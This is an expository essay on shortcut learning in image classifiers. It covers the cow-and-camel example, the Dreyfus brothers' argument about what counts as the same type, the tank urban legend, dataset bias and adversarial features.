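# Shortcut learning and texture bias: do neural networks generalize on cues that people would not use?

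## How a network can give right answers for the wrong reason

In shortcut learning, a machine-learning model learns a rule that gives correct answers on the examples used to train and test it but stops working when conditions change. The best-known suspected case is texture bias, in which image classifiers are thought to sort pictures by surface pattern, such as fur or hide, where people would use outline. Researchers have made similar criticisms of classifiers that rely on a photograph's background, medical networks that rely on the marks of a particular hospital, and language models that rely on incidental patterns in wording. The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer, raised a related concern earlier, arguing in 1988 and 1992 that a network might group things in ways that people would not, however well it did on its examples. People still dispute whether the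 failures support their argument or only show that the examples were badly chosen.

### What a high test score establishes

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. The rule a modern classifier uses to choose a label comes from training on examples, not from a programmer writing it by hand. A neural network starts as a very large formula whose adjustable numbers, the weights, have random values. For each labelled example in training, a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and an optimizer adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. When training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the network's decision rule is the way the formula assigns a label to every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the training set.

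A network could reach a perfect score on its training examples by memorizing them. To guard against this, developers randomly split their examples before training, train the network on one part, and test it on the other. Statisticians call the two parts independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., meaning that every example in either part comes from the same source by the same method of sampling. A high score on the held-out part shows that the network did more than memorize, and it helps predict how often the network will be right on new examples of the same kind.

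There is a theorem behind the forecast. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, restate it for an idealized learner that returns the shortest rule consistent with its training data, where length means the number of bits it takes to write the rule down. If that rule takes $k$ bits and fits $n$ examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its error rate on fresh examples from the same source is at most

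$$\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For 1,000 examples, a rule of 20 bits and 95% confidence, the limit is about 1.7%. The formula doesn't take into account what the rule responds to. As Yang and colleagues point out, two predictors can fit the same training data and have comparable guarantees, yet disagree everywhere else.

### Cues and shortcuts

A cue is any property of the input that can indicate the label, such as an outline, a fur pattern, or a word. (Much of the literature also calls this a "feature", but that word is more useful for what a network has learned to detect.) Most inputs contain several cues, and you can't tell from the answers alone which ones the network used.

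Animal psychologists met this problem long before computer scientists did. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart subtly different colours, although rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent colour vision disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. The anecdote rests on a personal communication, so it is weak evidence, but it illustrates the mistake clearly.

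The same paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on test data of the same kind but fails when conditions change, and later work still cites this definition. Geirhos and colleagues reach it by elimination. Only some of the rules a network could carry out fit the training data. Some of those fail on held-out examples because they depend on quirks of individual training pictures. This is overfitting, and the ordinary test catches it. Among the rules that pass that test, shortcuts fail on examples that differ systematically from the training set, while the intended rule still works. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions under which a model was trained and those under which people use or test it. Without one, a shortcut and the intended rule produce the same answers.

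"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have sorted these pictures by at least three rules. It could use shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the experimenters changed the layout, it did no better than random guessing, so it had learned position. Nothing in the training pictures marked that as a mistake. People would typically use shape here, though the paper acknowledges that which rule counts as intended lies "in the eye of the beholder".

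Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) write in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut, and they find three in use. The first is the 2020 definition, which is based on failure under changed conditions. Under the second, a cue is a shortcut if its link with the label is not causal, and so may not last. Under the third, a cue is a shortcut if tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the input can overturn it. A pattern invisible to people might meet the third definition and yet predict the label well in new photographs, so it would be odd to call it a failure under changed conditions. The 2020 definition has the advantage that an experimenter can check it directly, by changing the conditions and counting the errors.

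### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example, an imagined network that learns to tell cows from camels when most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts. The numbers below are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

Suppose a network is trained on 500 photographs of cows, all on grass, and 500 of camels, all on sand. It could learn to tell them apart by the animal's shape or by the ground. Either rule gets all 1,000 training photographs right. Either also gets every held-out photograph right, because in a random split the held-out cows are also on grass and the held-out camels on sand. If the network is then tested on 100 photographs of cows on sand, the shape rule labels all of them correctly, but the ground rule labels all of them "camel".

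Testing on more held-out photographs, however many, would not have revealed the problem, because cows on grass fit both rules equally well. If the ground is the simpler thing to describe, the formula above even gives rule B the better guarantee.

Now suppose that 25 of the 500 cows in the training set (5%) stand on sand and the other photographs stay the same. Rule A still fits all 1,000 photographs, but Rule B gets those 25 wrong.

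| Photographs | Rule A (shape) | Rule B (ground) |
|---|---|---|
| Training set, every cow on grass | 100% | 100% |
| Held-out photographs of the same kind | 100% | 100% |
| 100 new cows on sand | 100% | 0% |
| Training set with 25 cows on sand | 100% | 97.5% |

The data now count against rule B because rule A makes fewer errors. We can conclude this without deciding what a cow really is. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) contains a strict version of this inference, in which grass cannot be "cow" if it appears with cows in only 80% of the pictures. The paper also acknowledges a drawback of being so strict. If a few pictures labelled "cow" have no cow in them, the same reasoning would start to rule out the cow's own shape.

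A network may still keep a rule after training on examples that contradict it. Suppose the loss function is cross-entropy, the usual one for classifiers, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. A network that gives each label a probability of 50% on every photograph has an average loss of 0.69. A network that uses only the ground, and sets its probabilities as well as the ground permits, has an average loss of about 0.10, even with the 25 awkward cows in the collection. The ground alone therefore removes about 85% of the loss. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) makes the same point, describing background colour as a very easy signal whose use "barely hurts the loss". The network could then memorize the 25 exceptions and reach a perfect training score without learning the shape of a cow. The only sign of this on the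 held-out test would be a score near 97.5%, which many builders would be happy with.

Real networks can come to depend on a shortcut even when some training examples contradict it. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) blended a small handwritten digit into the corner of each picture in a standard ten-class collection. In one version, they forced the digit to match the picture's class in 15 of every 16 pictures and left it random in the rest, so roughly 5.6% of the pictures carried a digit for the wrong class. In another, they forced the match in 127 of every 128. Training on these skewed pictures lowered the networks' accuracy on clean pictures, where the digit was uninformative, so the networks had come to depend on the digit to some extent.

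Arjovsky and colleagues look for evidence in how correlations vary between data sources. Suppose that cows stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. This variation suggests that the link is an accident of where people took their pictures. They call a correlation spurious "when we do not expect it to hold in the future" as it held in the past. Builders usually shuffle data from all sources together before splitting it into training and test sets. Arjovsky and colleagues object that this destroys the information needed to tell a stable cue from an accidental one. The random split makes the held-out test fair, but it also prevents the test from showing which kind of cue a network relies on.

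Suppose that some of the photographs were taken in fog, so that the animal's outline is unreadable. The ground now helps where shape cannot, and the most accurate classifier for this collection uses both. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls failures of this sort structural, meaning that the best possible score on the training distribution requires the unwanted cue. Some formal definitions cover only this situation. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns programs that pick the best algorithm for a given problem, divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, and during use it carries none. In the collection where every cow stands on grass and every outline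 is clear, shape already settles every label, so the ground adds no information and is not spurious by this definition. Rule B still fails on a cow on a beach, however. The 2020 definition does cover this case, in which both rules fit the training photographs equally well, and that is a good reason to prefer it here.

### When the data run out

Underdetermination occurs when the training data fit several rules that disagree on new cases. Philosophers of science use the same word for the relation between evidence and theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They could not have bought six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples, and no further arithmetic can show which. Similarly, rule A and rule B both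 fit the photographs with no exceptions.

This also happens outside toy datasets. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. For each task, they trained the same design several times on the same data, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The resulting networks had equivalent held-out scores but behaved differently on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. This suggests that the data did not simply push every network towards the same wrong rule, because the networks should then have shared the same defects.

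When two rules fit the training data equally well, a network still ends up with some rule, and that rule determines how it labels the first cow it sees on sand. Which rule it learns depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit its training data. The idea goes back to a 1980 definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and DesJardins, 1995) quotes this definition and illustrates it with toy blocks. A learner finds out that a small blue cube stays put on a table and that a small red sphere rolls off. It will then class a small blue sphere as stable if it favours colour, or as unstable if it favours shape. Both rules fit the two examples, but only the preference for shape leads to the right prediction.

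"Bias" is a neutral term here, since a learner without any would have no basis for an answer about the blue sphere. The preference can come from the network's design, the loss function or the optimizer. In the star and moon experiment, every unit in the network's first layer had its own connection to every pixel, which makes position easy to pick up. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it applies the same small detectors all over the picture. They also count the training data as part of inductive bias, which Mitchell's definition does not. The narrower definition is better here because it separates what the examples determine from what the learner adds.

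If the 1,000 training photographs include 25 cows on sand, they contain evidence for using shape rather than ground, and a network that still relies on the ground has not used that evidence. If every cow is on grass, both cues fit the photographs equally well, so which one is used depends on the learner. People who saw those photographs would very probably go by the animal, but they would draw on a lifetime of experience with animals that walk about and leave the grass. A network trained from scratch has only the photographs and its design, yet it will still generalize. Geirhos and colleagues argue that networks typically fail by generalizing in a direction nobody intended, rather than by failing to generalize at all. This raises the question of where people's way of generalizing comes from, and whether a network could learn it from examples.

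On the Dreyfus view, a network classifies things by its own standard of similarity, which will match ours only if the network is like us in the relevant ways. On the data-fault view, shortcuts show only that the training data rewarded the wrong rule, so better data will remove them. On the real-cue view, some cues that people cannot see or do not use are truly predictive, and a network that relies on them has a different kind of knowledge and is not making an error.

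## The Dreyfus argument: what counts as the same type?

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who both taught at Berkeley, were sympathetic critics of neural networks. Hubert had argued since 1965 that giving computers facts and rules would fail to produce common sense. Stuart contributed an account of how people acquire skills. When neural networks came back into fashion in the 1980s, the brothers welcomed them, because a network could learn from examples without anyone first writing down a theory of the subject. But in their 1988 *Daedalus* essay, *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, they warned that the old problem of common sense might soon return in a new form.

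### An unexpected answer

Everyone who builds neural networks accepts that an intelligent network must generalize, which means that after seeing enough inputs paired with one output, it should give that output to further inputs of the same type. Dreyfus and Dreyfus ask what makes an input the same type. The designer has a definition in mind and calls the network a success if its answers to new inputs fit that definition, but the network received only examples. If it gives an unexpected answer, the designer may say that it failed to generalize. According to the brothers, one could "equally well say" that it had used a different definition all along and that the new input revealed the difference.

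They compare this with the "continue this sequence" questions in intelligence tests. Take the numbers 2, 4, 6. Nearly everyone continues with 8, but consider the formula

$$f(n) = 2n + c\,(n-1)(n-2)(n-3).$$

The second part of the formula is zero for the first three places, so the formula gives 2, 4, 6 whatever the value of $c$. In the fourth place it gives $8 + 6c$, which is 8 if $c$ is 0 and 14 if $c$ is 1, so we can get any fourth number by choosing $c$. If we are given the fourth number, the same problem arises for the fifth. The brothers argue that people still agree on 8 because most people share a sense of what is simple and reasonable.

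This is underdetermination, and people's shared sense of what is simple is part of their inductive bias. The brothers also ask whose bias decides what counts as a mistake. Hubert Dreyfus (1992) pursues this question in the new introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, where he imagines a system that classes mirror images of the same object as different, but classes any two objects as similar if both have some red on them. People normally see symmetric objects as similar, which he attributes to the kind of bodies they have. The system's grouping contains no logical error, but people would still call the system stupid because they could neither teach it their groupings nor learn from its own. On this account, when people say a learner "failed to generalize", they partly mean that it doesn't sort things as their community does.

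I think "equally well" is too strong, though, if our only evidence is one surprising answer. A network that had only memorized its examples would also give surprising answers, but it wouldn't have learned an alternative definition. Further tests can distinguish the two by showing whether the errors follow a pattern. The errors do follow one in the network that learned stars and moons by their position, since position explains both its early success and its later failure. Its designer could still fairly complain that the network generalized but didn't do the job it was built for.

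### The tanks in the forest

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) illustrated the argument in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* with a story that people have repeated ever since. In their telling, the US army wanted a network to recognize tanks partly hidden behind trees. Researchers photographed a wood without tanks, then the same wood with tanks behind the trees, and trained a network to separate the two sets. The network also did well on pictures from each set that they had kept out of training. To make sure, they took more pictures in the same wood, and the network failed completely on these. Eventually someone noticed that the original pictures without tanks came from a cloudy day and those with tanks from a sunny one, so the network had learned to tell a wood with shadows from a wood without them.

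This would be a clear example of a shortcut, since the rule passes the held-out test but fails when the weather changes. It also fits the brothers' point about definitions. Hubert remarks in the book that detecting shadows is "just as legitimate as detecting tanks".

The tank story probably never happened. The 1992 paper introduces it as a "legend". The book, published the same year, tells it in nearly the same words but drops that qualification, as Jeff Kaufman pointed out in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). Neither text gives a source. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected several decades of retellings and found that they differ in almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the date is anywhere from the 1960s to the Gulf War. The tanks are in sunshine in some versions and under cloud in others. In a version told by the AI pioneer Marvin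 Minsky, the cue was a difference in how two rolls of film had been developed, not the weather. When a version cites a source, the citations lead back only to a fairly recent text, often one by Hubert Dreyfus.

At least one such project was real. In the early 1960s Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall built a small layered classifier to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. Their 1964 paper doesn't mention a failure, and a related study describes a processing step that removed absolute brightness from the pictures. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that detected tanks. He remembered standing up afterwards to say that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so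 the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. Branwen suggests that the story began with this comment, and that people later retold Fredkin's suggestion as a finding. That is a guess, and Fredkin's memory was fifty years old. But nobody has produced a report, a name or a date for the failure itself, and the lack of such details for so famous a failure is strong evidence that it didn't happen.

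Without the tank story, the Dreyfus brothers lose their one dramatic example of a network that used another definition of the type, but their reasoning about types doesn't depend on it. There are also better examples. Branwen quotes the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich on one of his own projects, in which student workers photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The trained classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that most affect the output, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. This is a first-hand account of his own mistake, though it is short and has no published figures.

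Neither the tanks nor the bubbles can support the conclusion the 1992 paper draws from the story, that a network must be like a human brain to generalize as people do. At most, they could show that one network, trained on one badly arranged set of pictures, relied on a cue its designers had overlooked.

### The designer's dilemma

If examples don't settle the type, a designer can try to settle it by restricting what the network can learn. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe how modellers did this in the 1980s. The modeller first decides which generalizations would be acceptable, a set called the hypothesis space, and then designs the network so that it can only compute rules in that set. A few examples will still fit several of these rules, but enough examples will leave only one. The network then gives every new input what the designer regards as the right answer.

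The brothers object that the good sense in these answers belongs to the designer. By ruling out some generalizations, the designer prevents the network from finding them even in situations where they would be appropriate. This does no harm in a toy problem, where everyone knows in advance what a reasonable answer looks like. But the brothers think that much of human intelligence consists in generalizing in ways that suit the context, and a network confined to one context's answers can't do that. So the designer has to choose between an unrestricted network, which may settle on a type nobody intended, and a restricted one, which will be sensible only where the designer foresaw what a sensible answer would be.

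Suppose a designer builds a network that ignores where things are in a picture. It could not have sorted the stars and moons by position, so the restriction is an improvement for that task. But the same network can't tell yes from no on a form where a tick in the left-hand box means yes and a tick in an identical right-hand box means no. Branwen describes a similar restriction that is routine in modern training. Developers make extra copies of each picture and brighten, darken, crop or flip them, because a dog is still a dog in a darker picture. A network trained this way would be much less likely to rely on the weather in the tank photographs, but it would be a poor choice for telling day from dusk. In both cases, somebody who already knew which differences matter passed that knowledge on to the network.

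Hubert extended the point from the design to the data. In supervised learning, he argues, the person who decides which cases are good examples is the one "furnishing the intelligence", and the network only captures it in its connection strengths. When conditions change, the network can't detect that its training no longer applies, so a person has to spot the failures and supply new cases. He gives the oil crisis of 1973 as a case where even the human trainer might no longer have known the right answers. His argument also applies to attempts to answer the brothers by improving the data. Photographing tanks in both kinds of weather would very likely have fixed the imaginary network, but only someone who knew that weather is irrelevant to tanks would think of doing it.

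The dilemma is much more convincing against narrow restrictions than against broad ones. A preference for short rules over long ones is also a restriction, but it isn't tied to forms, dogs or any other subject. The brothers don't show that such a general preference would fail outside the designer's context. They might answer that no fixed preference can fully account for context, and the book has a good example, which Dreyfus takes from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu. In a society Bourdieu described, handing back an identical object immediately amounts to refusing a gift. To return the gift properly, a person must wait and give something different. Whether two acts of giving are of the same type therefore depends on timing and occasion, and people raised in the practice see this without consulting a rule. It is hard to imagine a list of permitted generalizations that would cover this.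 But sorting photographs of animals is a very different task, because the label usually stays the same whatever the occasion.

### Networks that disagree with each other

The 1992 paper also makes a separate argument that is easily confused with the one about types. A network has so many adjustable parameters that even tens of thousands of training cases don't determine them all. The result therefore depends on details such as the starting weights, how the designer encodes the input, and the procedure for changing the weights. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, two networks can end up "agreeing on the training cases but differing completely" on new inputs. They conclude that if no two networks generalize alike, there is little reason to trust any one of them. They add that the successes reported at the time came from researchers who trained many networks and publicized the one that did best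 on a further set of test cases.

The argument about types compares a network with people, while this one compares networks with each other. The two comparisons can give different results. If every network trained on the cow and camel images used the ground as its cue, the networks would agree perfectly with each other but still not sort animals as people do.

"Completely" is an exaggeration, at least for new inputs of the same kind as the training set. Two networks that each label 95% of the held-out pictures correctly must give the same answer on at least 90% of them. They can differ freely only on the remaining pictures and on other kinds of input, where D'Amour and colleagues found differences between their retrained networks.

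The brothers think people are different in this respect. Experts in a field have seen different cases in different orders, yet they tend to agree about a new one, and learning by association alone doesn't explain why. The brothers explain it with their theory of skill. A beginner at chess follows explicit rules about things like material and control of the centre. With experience the player begins to see whole aspects of a position, such as a weakness on the king's side, and a master simply sees the right move. The master no longer uses the rules, but they still have an effect, because everyone who learned the same rules started their real experience with their brain in a similar state. Later experience changes each brain differently, though rarely by enough to produce totally different responses.

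Dreyfus and Dreyfus concede that a network's generalizations might no longer be arbitrary if it could begin with something like a student's grasp of the rules and only then learn from cases. People who quote the paper for the tank story tend to leave this out. Dreyfus and Dreyfus see no obvious theoretical reason why networks could not succeed at chess, where biological needs and social behaviour hardly matter. They leave open the possibility, "though by no means the certainty", of artificial expertise in isolated domains. The obstacle they see is practical. Nobody knew how a brain supports a beginner's conceptual thinking, so nobody knew how to build a network that started with it.

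The book, from the same year, reports a result that makes the rules look less necessary. A backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro reached the level of a good human tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, with no principles or correct moves from experts. Dreyfus suggests that accurate generalization may not be essential in backgammon. That may be right, but games should be an exception to the argument about types for a simpler reason. The rules of the game decide who has won, so a network can learn which positions belong together without sharing people's sense of what is reasonable.

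### From "perhaps" to "must"

At different times, the Dreyfus brothers gave different accounts of what a network would need in order to share people's sense of what counts as the same type. Their exact wording matters because later evidence can only count against what they actually claimed.

In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that "perhaps" a network must share the brain's size, architecture and initial connections. They added, without a "perhaps", that a network must also share our sense of which outputs are appropriate if it is to learn from its own experience rather than from answers its trainer has specified. It must therefore have our needs, desires and emotions, and a humanlike body that moves as ours does and can be injured. A classifier trained on photographs that people have labelled learns from specified answers, so this requirement does not apply to it.

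The 1992 paper makes a stronger claim. After the tank story, Dreyfus and Dreyfus say that a network "must" share size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and socialization with the human brain. They drop the earlier "perhaps" and the restriction to networks that learn for themselves, and they add socialization to the list. But the 1992 book keeps the "perhaps" and the shorter list, and draws the milder lesson from the tank story that a network must share our commonsense understanding of the world. The brothers published both versions in the same year, so it would be wrong to say that their view had hardened by 1992. The stronger version also fits poorly with the paper's own concession about chess.

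The book also gives the fullest argument for why needs and a body should matter. The argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a signal of how well it is doing instead of the correct answers. In a game, the programmer can use the score as the signal. Dreyfus argues that in ordinary human life no rule specifies how satisfying each action would be in each situation, and that people don't need one because they feel directly, through their needs, desires and emotions, whether what they are doing is appropriate. If these depend on a vulnerable body raised in a culture, a machine without such a body has no signal of this kind to learn from. The argument is weak where it assumes that the signal must come from inside the learner, since people could also judge a machine's actions and give it their verdicts. Dreyfus would presumably reply that the good sense was then theirs,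 as in the designer's dilemma.

Dreyfus (2004) returned to the question in *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, a paper on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, for whom perception depends on the skills of a living body. He asks what limits the possible generalizations enough for trial and error to succeed, if everything resembles everything else in an indefinitely large number of ways. He had made the same point about resemblance in 1992, against a project to give a computer common sense by entering millions of facts by hand, and in 2004 he applied it to neural networks as well. The mirror images illustrate the sort of constraint he had in mind in 1992, in which having a human body makes certain resemblances stand out before anyone has reasoned about them.

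### Three claims of different strength

The brothers' texts support at least three claims, and evidence for one may say little about the next.

| Claim | What it says | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Networks can class things in ways that people would not | Some networks with high test scores rely on cues that people would not use | Networks that always settle on the human cue, even when the examples leave a choice |
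| Middle | Networks will do this unless they resemble the human brain in size, architecture and initial connections | Better examples cure one odd grouping but leave others, while a more brain-like design reduces them generally | A network built quite unlike a brain that generalizes as people do |
| Strong | A humanlike body and a culture are required as well | Even a brain-like network without them will part from people in some contexts | A network without a body that generalizes as people do across many contexts |

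The argument about types is too weak to prove the middle claim. It shows that something besides the examples must select the rule, and in people this is presumably the brain together with its history. But it doesn't show that other things couldn't select the same rule. Very different mechanisms can make the same choice, as when a person and a short program both continue 2, 4, 6 with 8. To show that only something like our brains would generalize as we do, the Dreyfus brothers needed evidence about networks, and in 1992 they had very little.

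The middle claim could also become impossible to test. If a network unlike the brain turned out to generalize as people do, a defender could say that it must have been like us in the relevant ways after all. The 1988 list prevents this by fixing the relevant ways in advance. The strong claim has a similar problem with culture. A network trained on a great deal of human writing has no body, but whether it has been socialized is disputable, and experiments on such networks will be stronger evidence if that is settled beforehand.

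Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024), credit Hubert's 1992 book with raising the problems of selecting and labelling training data, and conclude that systems combining networks with explicit rules have not yet disproved him. One could use the research on shortcuts to argue, more ambitiously, that the brothers were right. They said that a network might follow its own definition of the type while appearing to follow ours, and researchers later found networks that did well on held-out tests by using position or bubbles.

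This reconstruction is sound for the weak claim, but it has a gap for the middle claim because every one of those networks learned from examples in which the unwanted cue worked. Showing that the Dreyfus brothers were right about more than the weak claim would take evidence that networks still rely on such cues when the examples count against them, or that networks and people use different cues when the examples favour neither.

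## Two replies: the data are at fault, or the cues are real but not human

Many researchers think that shortcuts come entirely from badly chosen examples, and that better examples would remove them. Others doubt that shortcuts are always a problem, because some of the cues that people don't use predict the label well. These replies conflict in practice, since removing a strange cue from the data may discard useful information.

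### What the training rewarded

The data-fault argument starts from the loss function, which rewards a network only for predicting labels. Suppose that in a collection of photographs, every boat is on water and no other object is. Water then predicts the label "boat", and, as with the cows on grass, the photographs alone give the network no basis for using hulls instead. On this view, the network learned a rule that fits its examples, and the people who chose the examples should choose better ones.

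The boats come from *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), in which the computer-vision researchers Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros showed how much the choice of examples matters. They took 1,000 pictures from each of twelve well-known image collections and trained a program to name the collection each picture came from. This should have been very hard, since most of the collections were meant to sample the visual world as widely as possible. But the best program was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, and it was still improving as the training set grew. Given only cropped cars from five collections, a program still named the right collection 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One collection favoured side views, another racing cars, and a third cars partly hidden behind small objects.

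They then trained programs to find pictures containing cars, each on one collection, and tested each program on all six collections. They scored the programs by average precision, which measures how well a program ranks pictures with a car above pictures without one. The average score was 53.4% when the training and test pictures came from the same collection and 27.5% when they came from different ones. Programs trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9% to an average of 26.7% on the other collections, while those trained on PASCAL fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%. Some of that contrast reflects how easy Caltech-101's own test pictures are. Because the learning method was the same throughout, the difference must come from the pictures.

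These programs were not neural networks but support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that draws a boundary between classes using hand-designed measurements. This supports the view that the data are at fault, because it suggests that narrow examples mislead very different kinds of learners. Having a mammal's brain and body does not always prevent the problem either. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen mentions the dogs that the Soviet army trained to attack German tanks in the Second World War. Their handlers had trained them on Soviet tanks, and in battle the dogs ran towards Soviet tanks, apparently because they recognized the fuel.

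Torralba and Efros, however, put only part of the blame on the data. They point out that a person also learns to see in a small part of the world, with its own peculiarities, and copes well elsewhere. They reply that any reasonable learner would fail if trained on certain datasets. If the only "cars" in a collection are racing cars seen from behind, a learner has no evidence that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car. This is fair, but it leaves open what happens when a collection does contain enough evidence.

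### Repairing the data

To stop a classifier from using water as a cue for boats, Torralba and Efros recommend including many pictures of rivers, lakes and seas without boats, to "push" the "lazy classifier" into using the boat itself. In an invented set of 500 photographs of boats on water and 500 photographs without boats, the rule "water means boat" is always right if the photographs without boats show only streets and fields. If half of them show empty water, the rule gets 250 wrong and is 75% accurate. If all of them show water, it is no better than guessing.

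On the data-fault view, a network should stop relying on a cue once it no longer helps predict the label in the training data. The clearest test uses a cue that carries no information, as when every picture shows water. A few exceptions, like the 25 cows on sand, are not enough for a fair test. If a network keeps using water when 5% of the pictures count against it, a defender of the data-fault view can reasonably say that the repair was too small. The defender can't give that reply if the network keeps using water when every picture shows it.

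Branwen goes further and argues that dataset bias is real but self-limiting, because ordinary practice already corrects much of it, and that the tank story exaggerates the problem. Modern classifiers usually learn from huge collections such as ImageNet, whose million or so pictures cover a thousand classes and come from many photographers, places and cameras. A cue that works for one class is unlikely to work for hundreds of others, and training tends to replace it with patterns that work more widely. Builders of a specialized classifier often start from a network trained in this way, so it already responds to edges and shapes before it sees their few hundred pictures. When bias in the data causes a system in use to make mistakes, those mistakes also supply new examples that count against the bias.

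Branwen's evidence includes Torralba and Efros's results, because performance never fell to nearly zero in their comparisons. But the scores should be compared with that of a random ranking, which would be about 5% in their car tests, since 50 pictures had a car and 1,000 did not. Programs trained on Caltech-101 scored 7.5% on one of the other collections, which is close to random. Most of the scores were well above that, so Branwen is right that the programs usually learned something about cars, though sometimes not much.

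One of Branwen's own examples also shows the limits of starting from a widely trained network. In a competition to identify fish in photographs taken on fishing boats, Gidi Shperber adapted a network already trained on ImageNet. The network solved the problem almost at once but failed on the competition's validation pictures, because the particular boat was an easy cue to the kind of fish, and the earlier training didn't stop the network from using it. The claim that the problem limits itself has a similar gap, because a mistake becomes a useful example only if somebody notices it and supplies the right label.

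The Dreyfus answer to all such repairs is again the designer's dilemma, because whoever adds pictures of empty lakes has already decided that the label refers to the boat and not the water. Torralba and Efros come close to agreeing when they write that a bias-free picture of the visual world makes little sense "without specifying the observer and the task". They say that a wandering bird perceives a completely different reality from a wandering person. Their practical advice has the same limit. They noticed that nearly all the mugs in an image search had the handle on the right and suggest flipping pictures to correct this, but warn that flipping also reverses any writing.

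Randomizing how data are collected answers part of this objection. After Thomas Dietterich's classifier learned to recognize insects by the bubbles around them, he concluded that one should "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". If his students had photographed the insects in random order, the bubbles would no longer have matched the species, and nobody would have had to think of bubbles. So a person can repair data without first listing everything that doesn't matter. But randomizing only breaks links that the collecting process created. Boats are mostly on water whatever order someone photographs them in, so a person still has to decide whether water should count.

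### Patterns too fine to see

A cue might predict the label wherever people take photographs, not just in one collection. Better data would not remove such a cue, and it isn't obvious that anyone should want to remove it. The main evidence that such cues might exist comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. To make one, an attacker keeps the trained network's weights fixed and adjusts the picture, within a strict limit, until the network mislabels it. In a famous case, a network recognized a panda but, after a change that people couldn't see, labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

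Many researchers took this to mean that networks had picked up meaningless noise from their training sets. As the philosopher Cameron Buckner recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), they also expected each alteration to work only against the network it was made for. But the same altered picture often fooled other networks, which even gave it the same wrong label. That would be strange if each network had memorized its own noise.

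Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the alterations change real cues that people can't see. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number, which makes it close to a cue in the sense used so far. With two classes, they write the label $y$ as $+1$ or $-1$, and scale $f$ to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is *useful*, to degree $\rho > 0$, if it matches the label on average:

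$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ \ge\ \rho.$$

It is *robustly useful*, to degree $\gamma > 0$, if it still matches the label after an attacker has made the most damaging change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma.$$

If an outline detector gives the right sign for 80 pictures out of 100, its usefulness is $0.8-0.2=0.6$. If an attacker can flip it on 10 of those 80, its robust usefulness is $0.7-0.3=0.4$. A detector of some very fine pattern might be right on 90 pictures, for a usefulness of 0.8, but if tiny changes can flip all 90, its robust usefulness is $-1$. The fine pattern is then a useful, non-robust feature. Ordinary training distinguishes the two detectors only by how well they predict, and the fine pattern predicts better. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to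 a classifier" than any other equally predictive feature.

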